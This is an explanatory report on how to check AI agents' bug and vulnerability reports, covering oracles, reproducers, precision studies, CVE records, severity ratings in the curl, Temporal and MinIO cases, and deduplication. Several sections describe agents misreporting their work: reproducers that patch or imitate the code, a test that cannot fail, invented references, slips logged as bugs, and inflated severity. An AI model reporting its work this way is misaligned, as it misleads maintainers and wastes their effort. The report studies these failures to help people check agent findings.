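There is often no ready way to tell whether a reported logic or permission bug is real, because the program runs as written. Suppose an office program lets managers read their staff's unfinished drafts. Nothing crashes, and every function returns what its programmer intended. This is a bug only if managers should not have that access, and that rule may not be written down. A checker has to find a written policy or ask the maintainer.

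Agents have been weak at writing checks for such errors. *How Effective Are They?*, a 2023 study, looked at 78 programming tasks in which language models wrote small programs to test a library. For 15 of the tasks, the human-written programs included a check that could catch wrong results as well as crashes, but none of the model-written programs did. Those models are now very old, but the difficulty remains. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* analyses 255 bug reports from software for running agents and finds that many concern silent errors with no well-defined oracle (a way to tell whether a result is correct).

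A reviewer can test the oracle, which is the check that decides whether a behavior counts as a bug. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) includes a step that checks whether the test would raise an alarm even if the function had no bugs. If it would, the alarm is not evidence of a bug. The specification also needs checking, because it can change. Zhao and colleagues describe a report that an operation in the Rust language was forbidden. Their system compared two versions of Rust's documentation, found that the rule had changed, and correctly rejected the report.

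### How a reproducer can mislead

A reproducer may call an internal function in a way that no real caller would. *Agents reported thousands of bugs, how many were real?* (Butler and Gregory, 2025) describes a function that relies on its callers to check the input's size. A test that calls the function directly with an oversized input can crash it, although the actual program would never pass it one.

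This is a common problem in fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs. Fuzzing a library requires a driver, a small program that passes the inputs to the library. (Researchers also call it a fuzz harness, which is different from the harness around a model.) *CKGFuzzer* (2024) used a model to write drivers and got 199 distinct crashes. Its automatic analysis attributed 168 of them to drivers misusing the library. The analysis counted unclear cases as misuse, but the researchers inspected a tenth of the 168 by hand and agreed with the analysis every time.

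A later system had 15 true positives and 43 false crashes across 11 projects. According to *Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation* (2025), many of the false crashes occurred because the driver called internal functions before the library was ready or passed them impossible values. *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework* (2026) requires a sound driver to be free of bugs itself, call the library's functions in a valid order, use the public interface, and target functions that matter to an attacker.

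A reproducer can also change or replace the code under test. *Shepherding AI Reports*, a guide for people who sort security reports for Google's Chromium browser project, warns about reproducers that are actually patches to the browser. Zhao and colleagues saw agents write a separate program that imitated the software, then demonstrate the bug in the imitation. Such a copy may lack the checks that protect the original. Building the official release from scratch and running it with only the reproducer's input avoids both problems.

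Some reproducers run correctly but assert behaviour that the specification does not require. In one example, python-dateutil gave Easter 2480 as 19 April by one method and 5 May by another. Both dates refer to the same Sunday, because the first method uses the Julian calendar, which will be 16 days behind the ordinary one by then. The agent reported a bug on the grounds that 19 April 2480 is a Friday, which is true only in the ordinary calendar, and that Easter cannot fall in May, although Orthodox Easter did in 2024.

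Another defect in that report is that its printed test discards every error, including its own failed checks, so it cannot fail for any year. A checker who ran it would have seen it pass, and would have needed the separate script in the report to see the dates.

Finally, the output may be invented, as in Stenberg's example. Chromium's guide warns that models make up plausible sequences of steps that could never occur in the program. Other signs of invention are functions that don't exist, references to unrelated CVE records, claims of a crash without a stack trace, and long accounts of the possible damage with no code. The guide tells staff to skip the prose, check the references, and read the reproducer before running it. Berger also ran the advisories through a detector of AI-written text, but signs of AI authorship are much weaker evidence because a model can write up a real bug just as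 easily.

Zhao and colleagues tested how often agents produce invalid reproducers. They collected 192 reports about seven large programs, half true and half false, and asked agents either to write a working reproducer or to say that this was impossible. Anthropic's Claude Code rejected only 4 of the 96 false reports, and OpenAI's Codex rejected 14. For the rest, they produced reproducers that did not show a bug. Even for the true reports, 51 of Claude Code's 94 reproducers were invalid.

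The researchers' own system did much better, rejecting 82 or 92 of the 96 false reports, depending on the model. It had an advantage because it had already rejected half of those reports before. But it also rejected 40 or 47 of the 48 from public bug trackers, so the advantage explains little of the difference. The agents ran on models that are now several generations old, and newer models may do better. Still, an attached reproducer is weak evidence until someone else has run it.

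### When the agent made the mistake

Agents that use a mouse and a browser can also file false reports by mistaking their own slips for bugs. AI Village is a public experiment in which agents pursue long projects on ordinary computers. *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro*, by Kozobarich and Horwitz, describes a week in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro led other agents in documenting 26 bugs. The project's director told them that most of their problems were user error. On another occasion, Gemini 3 Pro asked for a human volunteer to repeat some reported faults, and the faults could not be reproduced. Gemini 2.5 Pro also tried to click a chat icon that did not exist, opened the calculator instead, and recorded a "chat-to-calculator bug".

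*I'm Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected* is an agent's account of running an online shop. It lists faults such as an unresponsive button and a drawing program that kept opening by itself. An editor's note attributes most of them to the agent misplacing clicks and filling in fields incorrectly.

Kozobarich and Horwitz are enthusiasts who watched the experiment from outside, and they do not present their account as rigorous. But they noticed that other models came to accept the reported bugs as real, so agreement among agents that share notes is not independent confirmation. If an agent found a bug by using a screen, a person should repeat the clicks by hand.

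### How often reports have held up

In 2025, Butler and Gregory presented SM-100, a benchmark of 100 known bugs from more than 84 public projects. They chose bugs with clear consequences, such as lost data or a crash, and left out style and design issues. Each agent received a list of files from the part of the project that contained the bug, with no hint about what was wrong. The researchers judged by hand the agents' reports that did not match the known bugs.

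A basic agent, little more than a model in a loop with a few tools, found five or six of the 100 bugs, and 97 per cent of its reports were false. Three commercial agents produced roughly 900 to 1,300 reports each, of which 3 to 10 per cent were real. Codex had the highest share of real reports, at 45 per cent. The ranking needs some caution because Butler and Gregory ran Bismuth, which sold a competing agent, and their own product found the most benchmark bugs. The models behind these results are also long out of date.

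Maaz and colleagues ran their agent on 100 Python packages and got 984 reports. Two of the researchers reviewed 50 reports drawn from the four fifths that a model had scored highest. They judged 56 per cent to be valid bugs (confidence interval 42 to 70 per cent), but only 32 per cent to be both valid and worth sending to a maintainer. They often disagreed before discussing their verdicts. If none of the lowest-scored fifth were valid, about 45 per cent of all 984 reports would be.

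The largest recent test, *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026), covers ordinary bugs in 20 projects written in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript. It lists 2,457 bugs that the projects' maintainers fixed in the 18 months after 1 January 2025. Ten models searched the code as it stood on that date. In the main test, at most 8.1 per cent of any model's findings matched a bug on the list.

Most of the other findings were real. A panel of model judges examined 100 findings from each of nine models and had to demonstrate each bug on realistic input. It confirmed about 85 per cent of the findings on which it reached a verdict, though the share was between 64 and 73 per cent for three of the weaker models. A person who graded 180 findings without seeing the panel's answers agreed with it on 93 per cent of the 131 where both reached a verdict. On the other 49, at least one of them could not decide.

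The agents found different kinds of bugs from the ones maintainers fixed. Wrong arithmetic or comparisons made up 18.5 per cent of the agents' findings but 9.9 per cent of the maintainers' fixes. Maintainers more often fixed code that failed to handle a type of input it was supposed to support. Asking for more findings also lowered the share that matched a maintainer's fix. One model reported 65 bugs when given a single simple request per project, and 32 per cent matched a fix. When Paina and colleagues had it search the files in small groups, it reported 2,774 bugs, and 7 per cent matched.

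| Study | Software searched | Who judged the reports | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butler and Gregory, basic agent | Parts of more than 84 public projects | The benchmark's makers | 3% |
| Maaz and colleagues | 100 Python packages | Two of the researchers | 56% |
| Zhao and colleagues, before filtering | 12 large programs, including Firefox | Three of the researchers, using their system | about 4.5% |
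| Paina and colleagues | 20 smaller projects | A panel of models, with human checks | 85% |

The studies in the table measured precision in different settings, so their figures don't show a steady rise that one study interrupts. Zhao and colleagues used a simple agent that looked for code resembling past bugs, in programs that experts had already tested heavily. They also counted only new bugs, so duplicates lowered their figure. Paina and colleagues searched old code and did not require a bug to be new. Precision in one of these settings is a poor guide to precision in another, even for the same model.

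### What a CVE record, an acknowledgement and a merged fix prove

All six reported SQLite flaws that Berger examined had CVE records, and the US National Vulnerability Database listed them with scores from 7.5 to 9.8 out of 10. Red Hat gave one of them a 10.0 and lowered it to 7.6 the next day, although the stated version didn't contain the function that the reported flaw depended on. Berger's wider audit concluded that 54 of the account's 55 advisories were fabricated.

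The organisations that assign CVE numbers often cannot check the bug reports they receive. MITRE, a non-profit that helps run the CVE system, assigned the SQLite numbers. Coopersmith (2026) explains in *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S* that MITRE and most others who assign numbers for someone else's software rely on the honour system. They may lack the money, the software or the details to reproduce a bug. SQLite's lead developer, Hipp (2026), wrote in *Fake CVEs against SQLite* that MITRE never contacted his team about the reports.

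SQLite warns on its vulnerability page that some researchers earn rewards based on the number and severity of the CVE records they write. A CVE record proves that someone filed a report and that an authorised body gave it a number. It is stronger evidence that the bug is real if the software's own project assigned the number, because its maintainers then had a chance to check the report.

A bug can be real even if its record has been withdrawn. MITRE appears to have rejected the whole batch on 31 July 2026. If that included the one advisory in which Berger found a real bug, MITRE rejected a valid record along with the false ones.

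A maintainer's acknowledgement is stronger evidence if the maintainer agrees that the behaviour is wrong. Maintainers know what they intended, and a checker lacks that knowledge for many logic and permission bugs. Zhao and colleagues reported 121 new bugs, of which developers confirmed 108 and had not yet decided on the other 13.

A merged fix is stronger evidence still, because a maintainer has changed the project in response, but it matters what changed. Two other reports from Zhao and colleagues led to revised documentation from developers who considered the behaviour intended, so neither report had found a bug in the code. The best evidence is a code change with a test that fails before it and passes afterwards. Projects adopted 46 of the reproducers from Zhao and colleagues as permanent tests of this kind.

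The lack of a fix is much weaker evidence that a reported bug isn't real. Maintainers may not have read the report, or they may agree with it but have more urgent work. Paina and colleagues estimate that, at the maintainers' current pace, more than two thirds of the valid bugs in the agents' reports would still be unfixed after ten years.

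## How to check whether a bug is a vulnerability and how serious it is

A working reproducer shows that a program misbehaves, but the misbehaviour may be useless to an attacker. Counting vulnerabilities therefore also requires checking whether anyone could use each bug to get past a protection, and how much harm they could then do.

### What turns a bug into a vulnerability

A checker can start by identifying what access an attacker needs, what the bug lets them do, and which of the project's security promises that breaks. If the checker can't identify all three, the bug may still be bad, but nobody has shown that it is a vulnerability.

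How serious a bug is depends largely on who supplies the input that triggers it. Anthropic's dashboard lists two flaws in which a program writes outside the memory it set aside. One, rated critical, is in FreeRDP, a program for controlling a remote computer, in the code for sharing a clipboard with that computer. The other, rated low, is in OpenSC, a toolkit for smart cards, in code that reads a settings file. The ratings probably differ in large part because a stranger's computer can send clipboard data, whereas settings files normally come from whoever runs the program.

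Some attacks also require an account, a password or access to the internal network. The more access an attacker needs beforehand, the less they usually gain from the bug. For example, administrators gain nothing from a bug that lets them delete any file if they can already do so from a menu.

Next, the checker has to name the boundary that the attacker crosses. EchoRelay's *The first AI scanner report that held up* (2026) describes a real bug that let no attacker cross one. EchoRelay, a small service that passes messages between web applications, lets customers hide the values of chosen fields from their logs. Two pages showed the hidden values, but only to the customer that had sent them. EchoRelay fixed the bug and called it closer to cosmetic than to a security hole. A company has reason to play down its own flaws, but if the description is accurate, the bug didn't let any customer see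 another's data.

The project must also have meant to defend that boundary. Nearly every scanner report that EchoRelay receives includes the complaint that strangers can see a list of the service's tools without signing in. The company publishes the list on purpose, and requires a sign-in to use any of the tools. Larger projects often write down a threat model, which describes the attacks they try to withstand. A software library's documentation may also say that programs calling the library must do a certain check themselves. The library then isn't flawed for leaving out that check, but a program that calls it without doing the check may be.

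### The 45 vulnerabilities reported to curl

In late October 2026, a curl maintainer enrolled the project in OSS-Scanner, Anthropic's free scanning service. On 5 November, the scanner sent the email mentioned earlier, which announced 45 security vulnerabilities and listed another 23 findings separately as ordinary bugs. Stenberg filed the 45 one by one over several days, to soften the impact on his team, and the maintainers reached these initial verdicts:

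| Maintainers' verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The fix suggested in the completely wrong report would have replaced correct code in curl with code that had the vulnerability the report described.

The judges found that 41 of the 45 reports in the batch (91 per cent) pointed to a real problem, but only 5 (11 per cent) described a vulnerability. The 91 per cent is the figure to compare with the 94.2 per cent on Anthropic's dashboard, which also counts real bugs that a maintainer may not treat as vulnerabilities. Someone who took the 94.2 per cent to be the share of reports that describe vulnerabilities would have expected about 42 in this batch.

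The 11 per cent might have been higher a year earlier, because curl has been gradually raising its threshold for low severity and now treats more of the unlikely or far-fetched problems as ordinary bugs. Stenberg does not estimate how many of the 36 would have passed as vulnerabilities then. The new threshold probably doesn't explain the whole result, because about 43 per cent of the vulnerability reports curl received earlier in 2026 turned out to be ordinary bugs, compared with 80 per cent of this batch. Stenberg concluded that the reports were of high quality but far too often presented bugs as vulnerabilities.

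The scanner rated all but one of the 45 as low severity, so it didn't exaggerate the harm much. Its main error was to give ordinary bugs a severity rating at all. The maintainers had not yet analysed the 23 findings that it classed as ordinary bugs, so some of those may be vulnerabilities.

The label matters to maintainers because a vulnerability takes more work than an ordinary bug. Besides fixing it, they have to work out when the mistake entered the code, write an advisory and publish a CVE record. Curl had asked for the scan, which found 41 real problems, but most were theoretical problems that no user had ever run into. Stenberg said the project might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial.

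### The earlier scan, in which five became one

Stenberg's *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) describes a similar case from May. Someone with access to Claude Mythos Preview ran it on curl's code and sent Stenberg the report. It listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities", but only the model had confirmed them. After several hours of work, curl's security team accepted one as a vulnerability and rated it low severity.

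Published accounts differ on what was wrong with the other four. According to *Claude Mythos Finds Only One Curl Vulnerability*, a summary by the threat-monitoring service OffSeq, three were already known vulnerabilities, which would make them real flaws that the model found too late. Stenberg, however, calls the three false positives because they pointed to shortcomings that curl's API documentation already describes. (An API is the set of functions that a library offers to other programs.) The fourth was an ordinary bug.

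A checker could have caught those three by reading the documentation. The scan covered the two directories that hold curl's source code, so the agent may never have opened the documentation.

The same report described about twenty ordinary bugs, with hardly any false positives. It was again less reliable about vulnerabilities, with only one of its five claims accepted. Five claims are too few for a useful percentage, and new bugs are unusually hard to find in curl. Earlier AI tools had already prompted 200 to 300 fixes there in the preceding eight to ten months. Stenberg saw no sign that Mythos was much better than those tools, but said it might do better on other projects.

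Curl's history also gives a quick check on claims of severe flaws in it. When Stenberg wrote in the spring, the project's last high-severity CVE dated from October 2023, and every one since had been low or medium. An agent that reports ten critical vulnerabilities in curl has probably misjudged their severity, though it could be right.

### How a critical rating becomes low or medium

Many severity ratings come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, or CVSS. An assessor answers standard questions about how an attack works and what damage it does, and a formula turns the answers into a score up to 10. Scores from 9.0 count as critical, from 7.0 as high, from 4.0 as medium, and below that as low. For example, Anthropic's dashboard gives 9.1 to a flaw in Ghost, a publishing platform, that an attacker without an account could use to read anything in the database.

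Claude also rated as critical a flaw in Temporal Server, which runs long sequences of tasks, called workflows, for other programs. Temporal separates different users' workflows into namespaces. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-DJBBBBPE · temporalio/temporal* (2026), the published record of the finding, explains that a function checked the ID of a user's namespace but not the namespace's name, which the user could also supply. A user could therefore submit the ID of their own namespace with the name of someone else's, and the request would run in the other namespace with the server's administrator rights.

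Temporal agreed that the flaw existed and scored it 2.3, which is low. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-5199* (2026), a copy of the CVE record at Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives some of the reasons. The attacker needs permission to write in a namespace on the same cluster and must know or guess the victim's workflow IDs. OSV's *CVE-2026-5199*, which reproduces part of the record in a public vulnerability database, adds that the server's internal components must have authority across namespaces, for example because the operator has installed a component called internal-frontend.

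Arawa's *Cross Namespace Access via Batch Operation* (2026), another copy of the record, lists the answers behind the score. Temporal judged that the attack was difficult, exposed no confidential data and could do only limited damage to workflows. Claude's report described internal-frontend as if every installation had it. Claude had found the flaw by reading code, and nobody had reproduced it when Anthropic sealed the report. Setting up a server to test the attack might have shown that the configuration mattered.

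According to Temporal, the privileged internal credential belongs to the server's own worker, and the bug lets an attacker act with that worker's privileges. Help Net Security describes the attacker's namespace as already holding the credential, which makes the flaw sound harder to exploit than it was.

MinIO, a system for storing files across many machines, had a flaw that let an attacker read files outside its storage folders. Claude rated the flaw critical, an outside security firm high, and MinIO medium. Anthropic no longer shows these ratings because it withdrew the report in August (Anthropic, *ANT-2026-BRQZSDGZ · minio/minio*, 2026), but Vulners, a vulnerability search service, still has them.

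According to *CVE-2026-42600 Detail* in the US National Vulnerability Database, the attacker must hold the cluster's root token, a signed pass that proves they have its most powerful credential. Whoever has that credential can presumably read everything stored in the cluster already, so the bug adds access to other files on the machine. The attacker could not change those files. GitLab's *CVE-2026-42600* (2026) notes that installations on a single machine were not affected.

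Both flaws were real, and in both cases the rating fell because of what an attacker needed to have first.

### Echo's comparison of 27 ratings

The two cases come from a comparison by Echo, a company that sells software supply chain security. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) reports that Echo checked Claude's severity ratings for 27 of Anthropic's published findings, all with CVE records, against independent CVSS scores and the maintainers' assessments. Of the 14 ratings that differed, 13 were too high and one, for a flaw in the data-processing tool jq, was too low. The comparison supported only one of Claude's eight critical ratings.

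Help Net Security gives only totals, but together with the Temporal and MinIO cases they leave just one way to fill in the full table:

| Claude's rating | Later critical | Later high | Later medium | Later low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical (8) | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| High (15) | 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Medium (4) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Twelve of the 14 ratings were off by a single step, while MinIO's fell by two and Temporal's by three. "One in eight critical ratings held" is accurate, but it may suggest that the other seven bugs were trivial, when five of them were still rated high.

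Echo has a commercial interest in the result because it sells help with assessing vulnerabilities. Ynetnews' *AI finds vulnerabilities faster* identifies the source as Echo's *Mythos Readiness Report*, which argues that companies now have more trouble judging which vulnerabilities matter than finding them. But the later ratings came from other people, and some of those ratings can be checked. Anthropic's dashboard lists the Temporal flaw as low, and the surviving MinIO ratings match Echo's. The jq case is less clear. Echo called Claude's rating too low, which would require an independent score of at least high, but the dashboard lists its only CVE record for jq as medium.

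The dashboard's own comparison between Claude and the outside firms, mentioned earlier, is much larger. Its 1,868 findings break down like this:

| Claude's rating | Firm: critical | Firm: high | Firm: medium | Firm: low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical (302) | 170 | 110 | 8 | 14 |
| High (1,128) | 14 | 1,079 | 23 | 12 |
| Medium (404) | 2 | 33 | 367 | 2 |
| Low (34) | 3 | 0 | 4 | 27 |

Claude and the firms disagreed on 225 findings, and Claude gave the higher rating in 169 of them (75 per cent). Claude also tended to give higher ratings in Echo's comparison, but the problem is milder here. The firms kept 56 per cent of the critical ratings, compared with one in eight in Echo's. Eight is a very small sample, and Echo's 27 findings were among the first Anthropic published, so they may not resemble later ones. The two comparisons also used different judges, and maintainers tend to rate findings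 lower than the firms do.

A count of "critical vulnerabilities" should therefore state who rated them. Anthropic's glossary defines three ratings: Claude's from its first analysis of the finding, the firm's from its review, and the maintainer's, if the maintainer provides one. Anthropic says in *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* that it will generally accept the maintainer's view when a maintainer disputes a rating.

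### Why ratings run high

The most obvious cause is that source code does not show how people use a program. An agent can see that a function trusts a token, but the code may not show who holds such tokens, whether a firewall shields the server, or how many customers use the affected setting. If the agent assumes the worst about each of these, it will give the bug a higher rating. Anthropic explains that maintainers often apply their own severity rules, which Claude does not have when it rates a finding. An operator could at least give the agent the project's documentation and threat model before asking for a rating.

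Critical ratings are also unreliable because critical findings are rare, even if the rater doesn't tend to score too high. In the dashboard's comparison, the firms rated 189 findings critical, and Claude had rated 19 of those (10 per cent) lower. The firms rated 1,222 findings high, and Claude had rated 110 of those (9 per cent) critical. The error rates are almost equal, but there were more than six times as many high findings as critical ones, so Claude wrongly added far more findings to the critical list than it left out.

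That cannot explain the worst misratings. Of the 55 of these findings that the firms rated low, Claude had rated 26 high or critical. The true share could be different, because severe findings tend to enter this comparison first. Temporal's flaw is a similar case, since the flaw was real but the agent missed its practical conditions.

Incentives probably push severity ratings up too. As SQLite's developers have warned, some researchers earn rewards that depend on severity. A company that sells an agent also gains more from a thousand critical flaws than from a thousand minor ones. Inside the harness, a report that sounds serious is more likely to pass a filter that selects for interesting bugs, so the filter favours overstatement even if the agent isn't trying to exaggerate. Reviewers who start with the most severe reports will then see the overstated ones early. This reasoning does not establish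 how much of the inflation incentives cause.

Outsiders could more easily separate these causes if Anthropic published its reasoning for each rating. In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity complained in June that the ledger listed severities without the CVSS answers behind them. With those answers, a reader could see whether Claude had misjudged the access an attacker needs, the difficulty of the attack or the damage. Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, sells vulnerability data and so has its own interest in this, but publishing the answers would make everyone's ratings easier to check, including Echo's.

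### When a low rating is too low

Maintainers know their software best, but they also have reasons to rate a flaw too low. A high rating can embarrass the project and force an urgent release, while calling the flaw an ordinary bug saves them from writing an advisory. By the spring of 2026, curl was receiving more than one security report a day, four to five times the rate of 2024. That workload makes a stricter threshold for vulnerabilities understandable, but a project could make it too strict. Curl partly guards against this by keeping the reports public, so anyone can examine the 36 findings it called ordinary bugs and dispute the verdict.

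Maintainers also cannot foresee every way their software will be deployed. Temporal's flaw affected the company's own cloud service under the same conditions as private servers, provided the attacker and victim were on the same section of the service. A business whose workflows run alongside those of other customers might worry more about deletion than a severity score of 2.3 suggests.

MinIO's medium rating may be too low for some operators as well. Docker's *CVE-2026-42600* points out that every machine in the cluster holds the secret needed to make a root token, so an attacker doesn't have to be an administrator to get one. The flaw is harmless on a single machine, but in a cluster, an attacker who takes over one machine can use it to read any file on the others that the MinIO program can read. That could be nearly every file if an operator misconfigures the cluster by running MinIO with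 full administrator rights.

Claude also sometimes rates a bug's severity too low. The firms raised 56 of its ratings, including three from low to critical. Anyone who discarded its low-rated findings without checking them would have missed those three.

An attacker can also combine flaws that look minor separately. A CVSS score normally covers one flaw at a time. If one bug gives a stranger limited access to a machine and another turns limited access into full control, each may get a moderate score, although together they let the stranger take over. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic's model started from a known memory error in Linux, found another in the code that schedules network traffic, and chained the two to gain full control of the machine. This took under a day and cost less than $2,000 in model fees.

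Some bugs are rated low because people assume an attack would take too much work, and agents are making that assumption less safe. In a test by Anthropic, Mythos Preview started from known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine and produced a working attack in 181 of 250 attempts. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, produced two. Nobody outside Anthropic has repeated the test, and it left out the browser's sandbox, which confines an attacker who has broken into one part of the browser. In Firefox itself, most of those attacks would presumably need another flaw to escape the sandbox, and a bug that only weakens a sandbox is easy to dismiss as minor when someone reports it alone.

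## How to count distinct bugs

Even if every report describes a real vulnerability with a fair rating, the total depends on what counts as one bug. Take the photograph program again, with its missing check on the length of captions. An agent could make 200 files with overlong captions, some of which crash the program when it opens the file and others when it draws a thumbnail. The missing check then counts as anything from zero to 200, depending on the unit:

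| Unit | What counts as one | Count here |
|---|---|---|
| Crashing input | A file that makes the program fail | 200 |
| Crash location | A place in the code where the program stops | 2 |
| Root cause | A mistake in the code | 1 |
| Fix | A change that removes the fault | 1, or more if the first attempt is incomplete |
| CVE record | A public identifier | 1, or 0 if nobody requests one |

Software can count crashing inputs and crash locations without anyone understanding the code. Most readers probably take "bugs" to mean root causes, and to count those, someone has to decide where one mistake ends and the next begins. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, Klees and colleagues (2018) use fixes to make that decision. If two inputs both crash a program, and neither does after a developer applies a fix, the inputs show the same bug. The fix has to be minimal, meaning it repairs only one mistake. They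 admit that the question of what makes a bug distinct is subjective and has no easy answer.

### The rule for CVE records

The CVE system uses a similar test. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, state that the organisations issuing CVE IDs "SHOULD assign different CVE IDs to different, Independently Fixable Vulnerabilities". If the photograph program also fails to check the length of the camera's name, that flaw gets its own ID, because a developer could fix either flaw without fixing the other. But if an arithmetic error produces a number that is too large, and the program writes past the end of its memory only because of that number, the two errors count as one vulnerability.

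Under the rules, an organisation that can't tell whether two issues can be fixed independently should issue one number, but if it can't tell whether two products share the vulnerable code, it should issue two. Products that do share the code must share a number. If a fix is incomplete, the organisation may issue a new number for the remaining flaw or keep the old one.

Much of this is advice, since "SHOULD" in the document means recommended. The rules also let each organisation decide what counts as "independently fixable", so two competent organisations can reach different totals for the same code. They can also merge or split records later, which changes the number of CVE records without anyone finding or fixing a bug.

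### Crash counts compared with known bugs

Klees and colleagues measured how far crash counts differ from a count of bugs based on fixes. They ran two fuzzers, AFL and AFLFast, on an old version of cxxfilt, a small tool that makes compiler-generated names readable. They collected 57,142 crashing inputs and traced almost all of them to nine bugs. Developers had since fixed most of the bugs, so the researchers built 812 versions of the program, one for each change to its source files, and ran every input on every version to see which change stopped the crash. They turned on AddressSanitizer and a second detector so that a memory error counted as a crash even if the program would have kept running.

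AFL calls a crash unique if the program took a step between two pieces of code that no earlier crash had taken, or skipped a step that all earlier crashes had taken. AFL applies this rule to each run separately, and under it the nine bugs produced 57,044 "unique" crashes.

Stack hashes, another common method, came closer. A stack hash is a fingerprint of the last few function calls before a crash, here the last three. The inputs produced 595 different hashes, an average of 66 per bug. One bug accounted for 362 of them, while another had 568 inputs that all gave the same hash.

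A hash miscounts bugs when it includes too many or too few calls. Suppose a function for formatting text damages a string, which then passes through a second function and crashes a third. A hash of three calls correctly gives every such crash the same fingerprint. A hash of five also includes the calls that led to the formatting function, so one bug looks like several. A hash of two leaves out the formatting function, so a bug in another function that damages strings would look the same.

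This last error is more dangerous for users because it hides bugs. About 16 per cent of the hashes in the experiment belonged to more than one bug. One bug had only two crashing inputs, and both shared their hashes with other bugs, so someone who kept one report per hash could have missed that bug.

Crash counts also distorted the comparison between the two fuzzers. AFLFast produced far more unique crashes than AFL, a difference so large that chance would almost never cause it. But it found only slightly more bugs, and that difference could plausibly have been luck. These figures come from one small program, and the researchers left open whether others behave the same way. They cite a study of different programs, by van Tonder and colleagues, which also found that both methods count too many bugs.

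Later researchers have found more reasons for the mismatch and some partial remedies. *FirmReBugger* (2026), a paper on software built into devices, gives the example of a crash in an interrupt handler, code that runs when the hardware signals for it. The program could be doing anything at that moment, so the same bug produces a different sequence of function calls each time. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (2018) describes RETracer, a tool that works backwards from the crash to the instruction that stored the bad value, which is usually nearer the mistake. *GPTrace* (Herter, 2025) uses a language model to turn the data from each crash into a list of numbers, then groups crashes with similar lists. This worked noticeably better than comparing function calls, but it can still group different bugs together if their crashes look alike.

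Some tests of AI models still count crashes for practical reasons. *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (Sheng, Kezic and colleagues, 2026) gave three Claude models 77 challenges, each with a program known to contain a bug. The researchers score each model by the number of distinct crash signatures it produces. A signature consists of the type of fault and up to three function names, and an input counts only if it crashes the program three times with the same signature. They acknowledge that a single defect can produce several signatures if the program can reach it by several routes, but they consider tracing every crash to its root cause by hand impractical. To limit overcounting, they count at most three signatures per challenge toward a model's score.

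One of the challenges uses PDFBox, a library for reading PDF files. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the three models overall, produced eight signatures there, while Claude Opus 4.8, the strongest, produced four. Haiku may have found more bugs in this case or more routes to the same bug, and we can't tell which from the signatures.

Sheng and colleagues leave the crash detector's own functions out of the signature, and a finding on Anthropic's dashboard shows why. Its title places an overflow in FreeRDP at line 827 of sanitizer_common_interceptors.inc, which is part of the crash detector and runs when a program copies memory. Unrelated overflows in other programs can stop at the same line, and a tool that identified bugs by that line would merge them all.

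### How one defect becomes many reports

Agents add to the problem because they also report bugs from reading code. If five functions call the caption code, an agent that reads each of them may report the missing check five times. Duplicates can still occur when each copy of the agent starts on a different file, as in Carlini and colleagues' setup, because several files can depend on one faulty function.

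Repeated runs produce duplicates too. In the cxxfilt experiment, every run found the same three of the nine bugs, so adding up the totals from ten runs would count those three as 30. No single run found more than eight, so it makes sense to run an agent several times, but the publisher has to combine the lists and remove the duplicates before counting.

Combining lists from different agents is harder because they describe the same mistake in different words. One agent might title its report "heap overflow when opening a photograph" and another might title its report of the same bug "caption length not validated", so a program that compares titles would count the bug twice.

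Copied or shared code can make one mistake appear in several products. Firefox and the email program Thunderbird use the same engine, but Mozilla publishes separate security advisories for them. *Mythos Mystery in Mozilla Numbers*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, counts 11 credits to Claude across five advisories from one day in April 2026. According to the post, most of these probably overlap, and the number of distinct bugs may be closer to the three in the main Firefox advisory.

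Finally, several people can report the same bug after running the same tool on the same project. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* describes the effect on Linux in May 2026. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called the project's security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable", with different people finding the same things with the same tools. He told people who find a bug with AI to assume that someone else has found it too.

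The total number of claimed bugs can be wrong even if no one exaggerates. If ten people each find and announce the same 20 bugs, their claims add up to 200, though they found only 20 distinct bugs.

### Removing duplicates by fixing bugs

The most reliable way to find out how many bugs a list contains is to fix them one at a time. Suppose an agent sends 40 reports about the photograph program, and each has a reproducer that works. The checker can proceed as follows:

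1. Group the reports by crash location. This gives 12 groups, which serve only to suggest where to start.
2. Take a report from the largest group and fix the mistake it describes.
3. Rerun all 40 reproducers, including those in other groups.
4. Treat every report whose reproducer has stopped failing as the same bug.
5. Pick one of the remaining reports and repeat until nothing fails.

The largest group has 11 reports, all of which crash in a function that copies text. The checker adds the missing check on captions, and nine of the 11 stop failing. So do six reports from other groups, because the overlong caption had damaged memory that the program only used later. These 15 reports describe one bug. The two that still crash in the copying function come from the unchecked camera name, which is a different mistake. The whole process might look like this:

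| Fix | Reports that stop failing | Reports still failing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Caption length | 15 | 25 |
| 2. Camera name length | 5 | 20 |
| 3. Place name length | 8 | 12 |
| 4. Image width | 5 | 7 |
| 5. Colour table | 4 | 3 |
| 6. Rotation setting | 2 | 1 |
| 7. Empty file | 1 | 0 |

The agent has found seven bugs, not 40 or 12.

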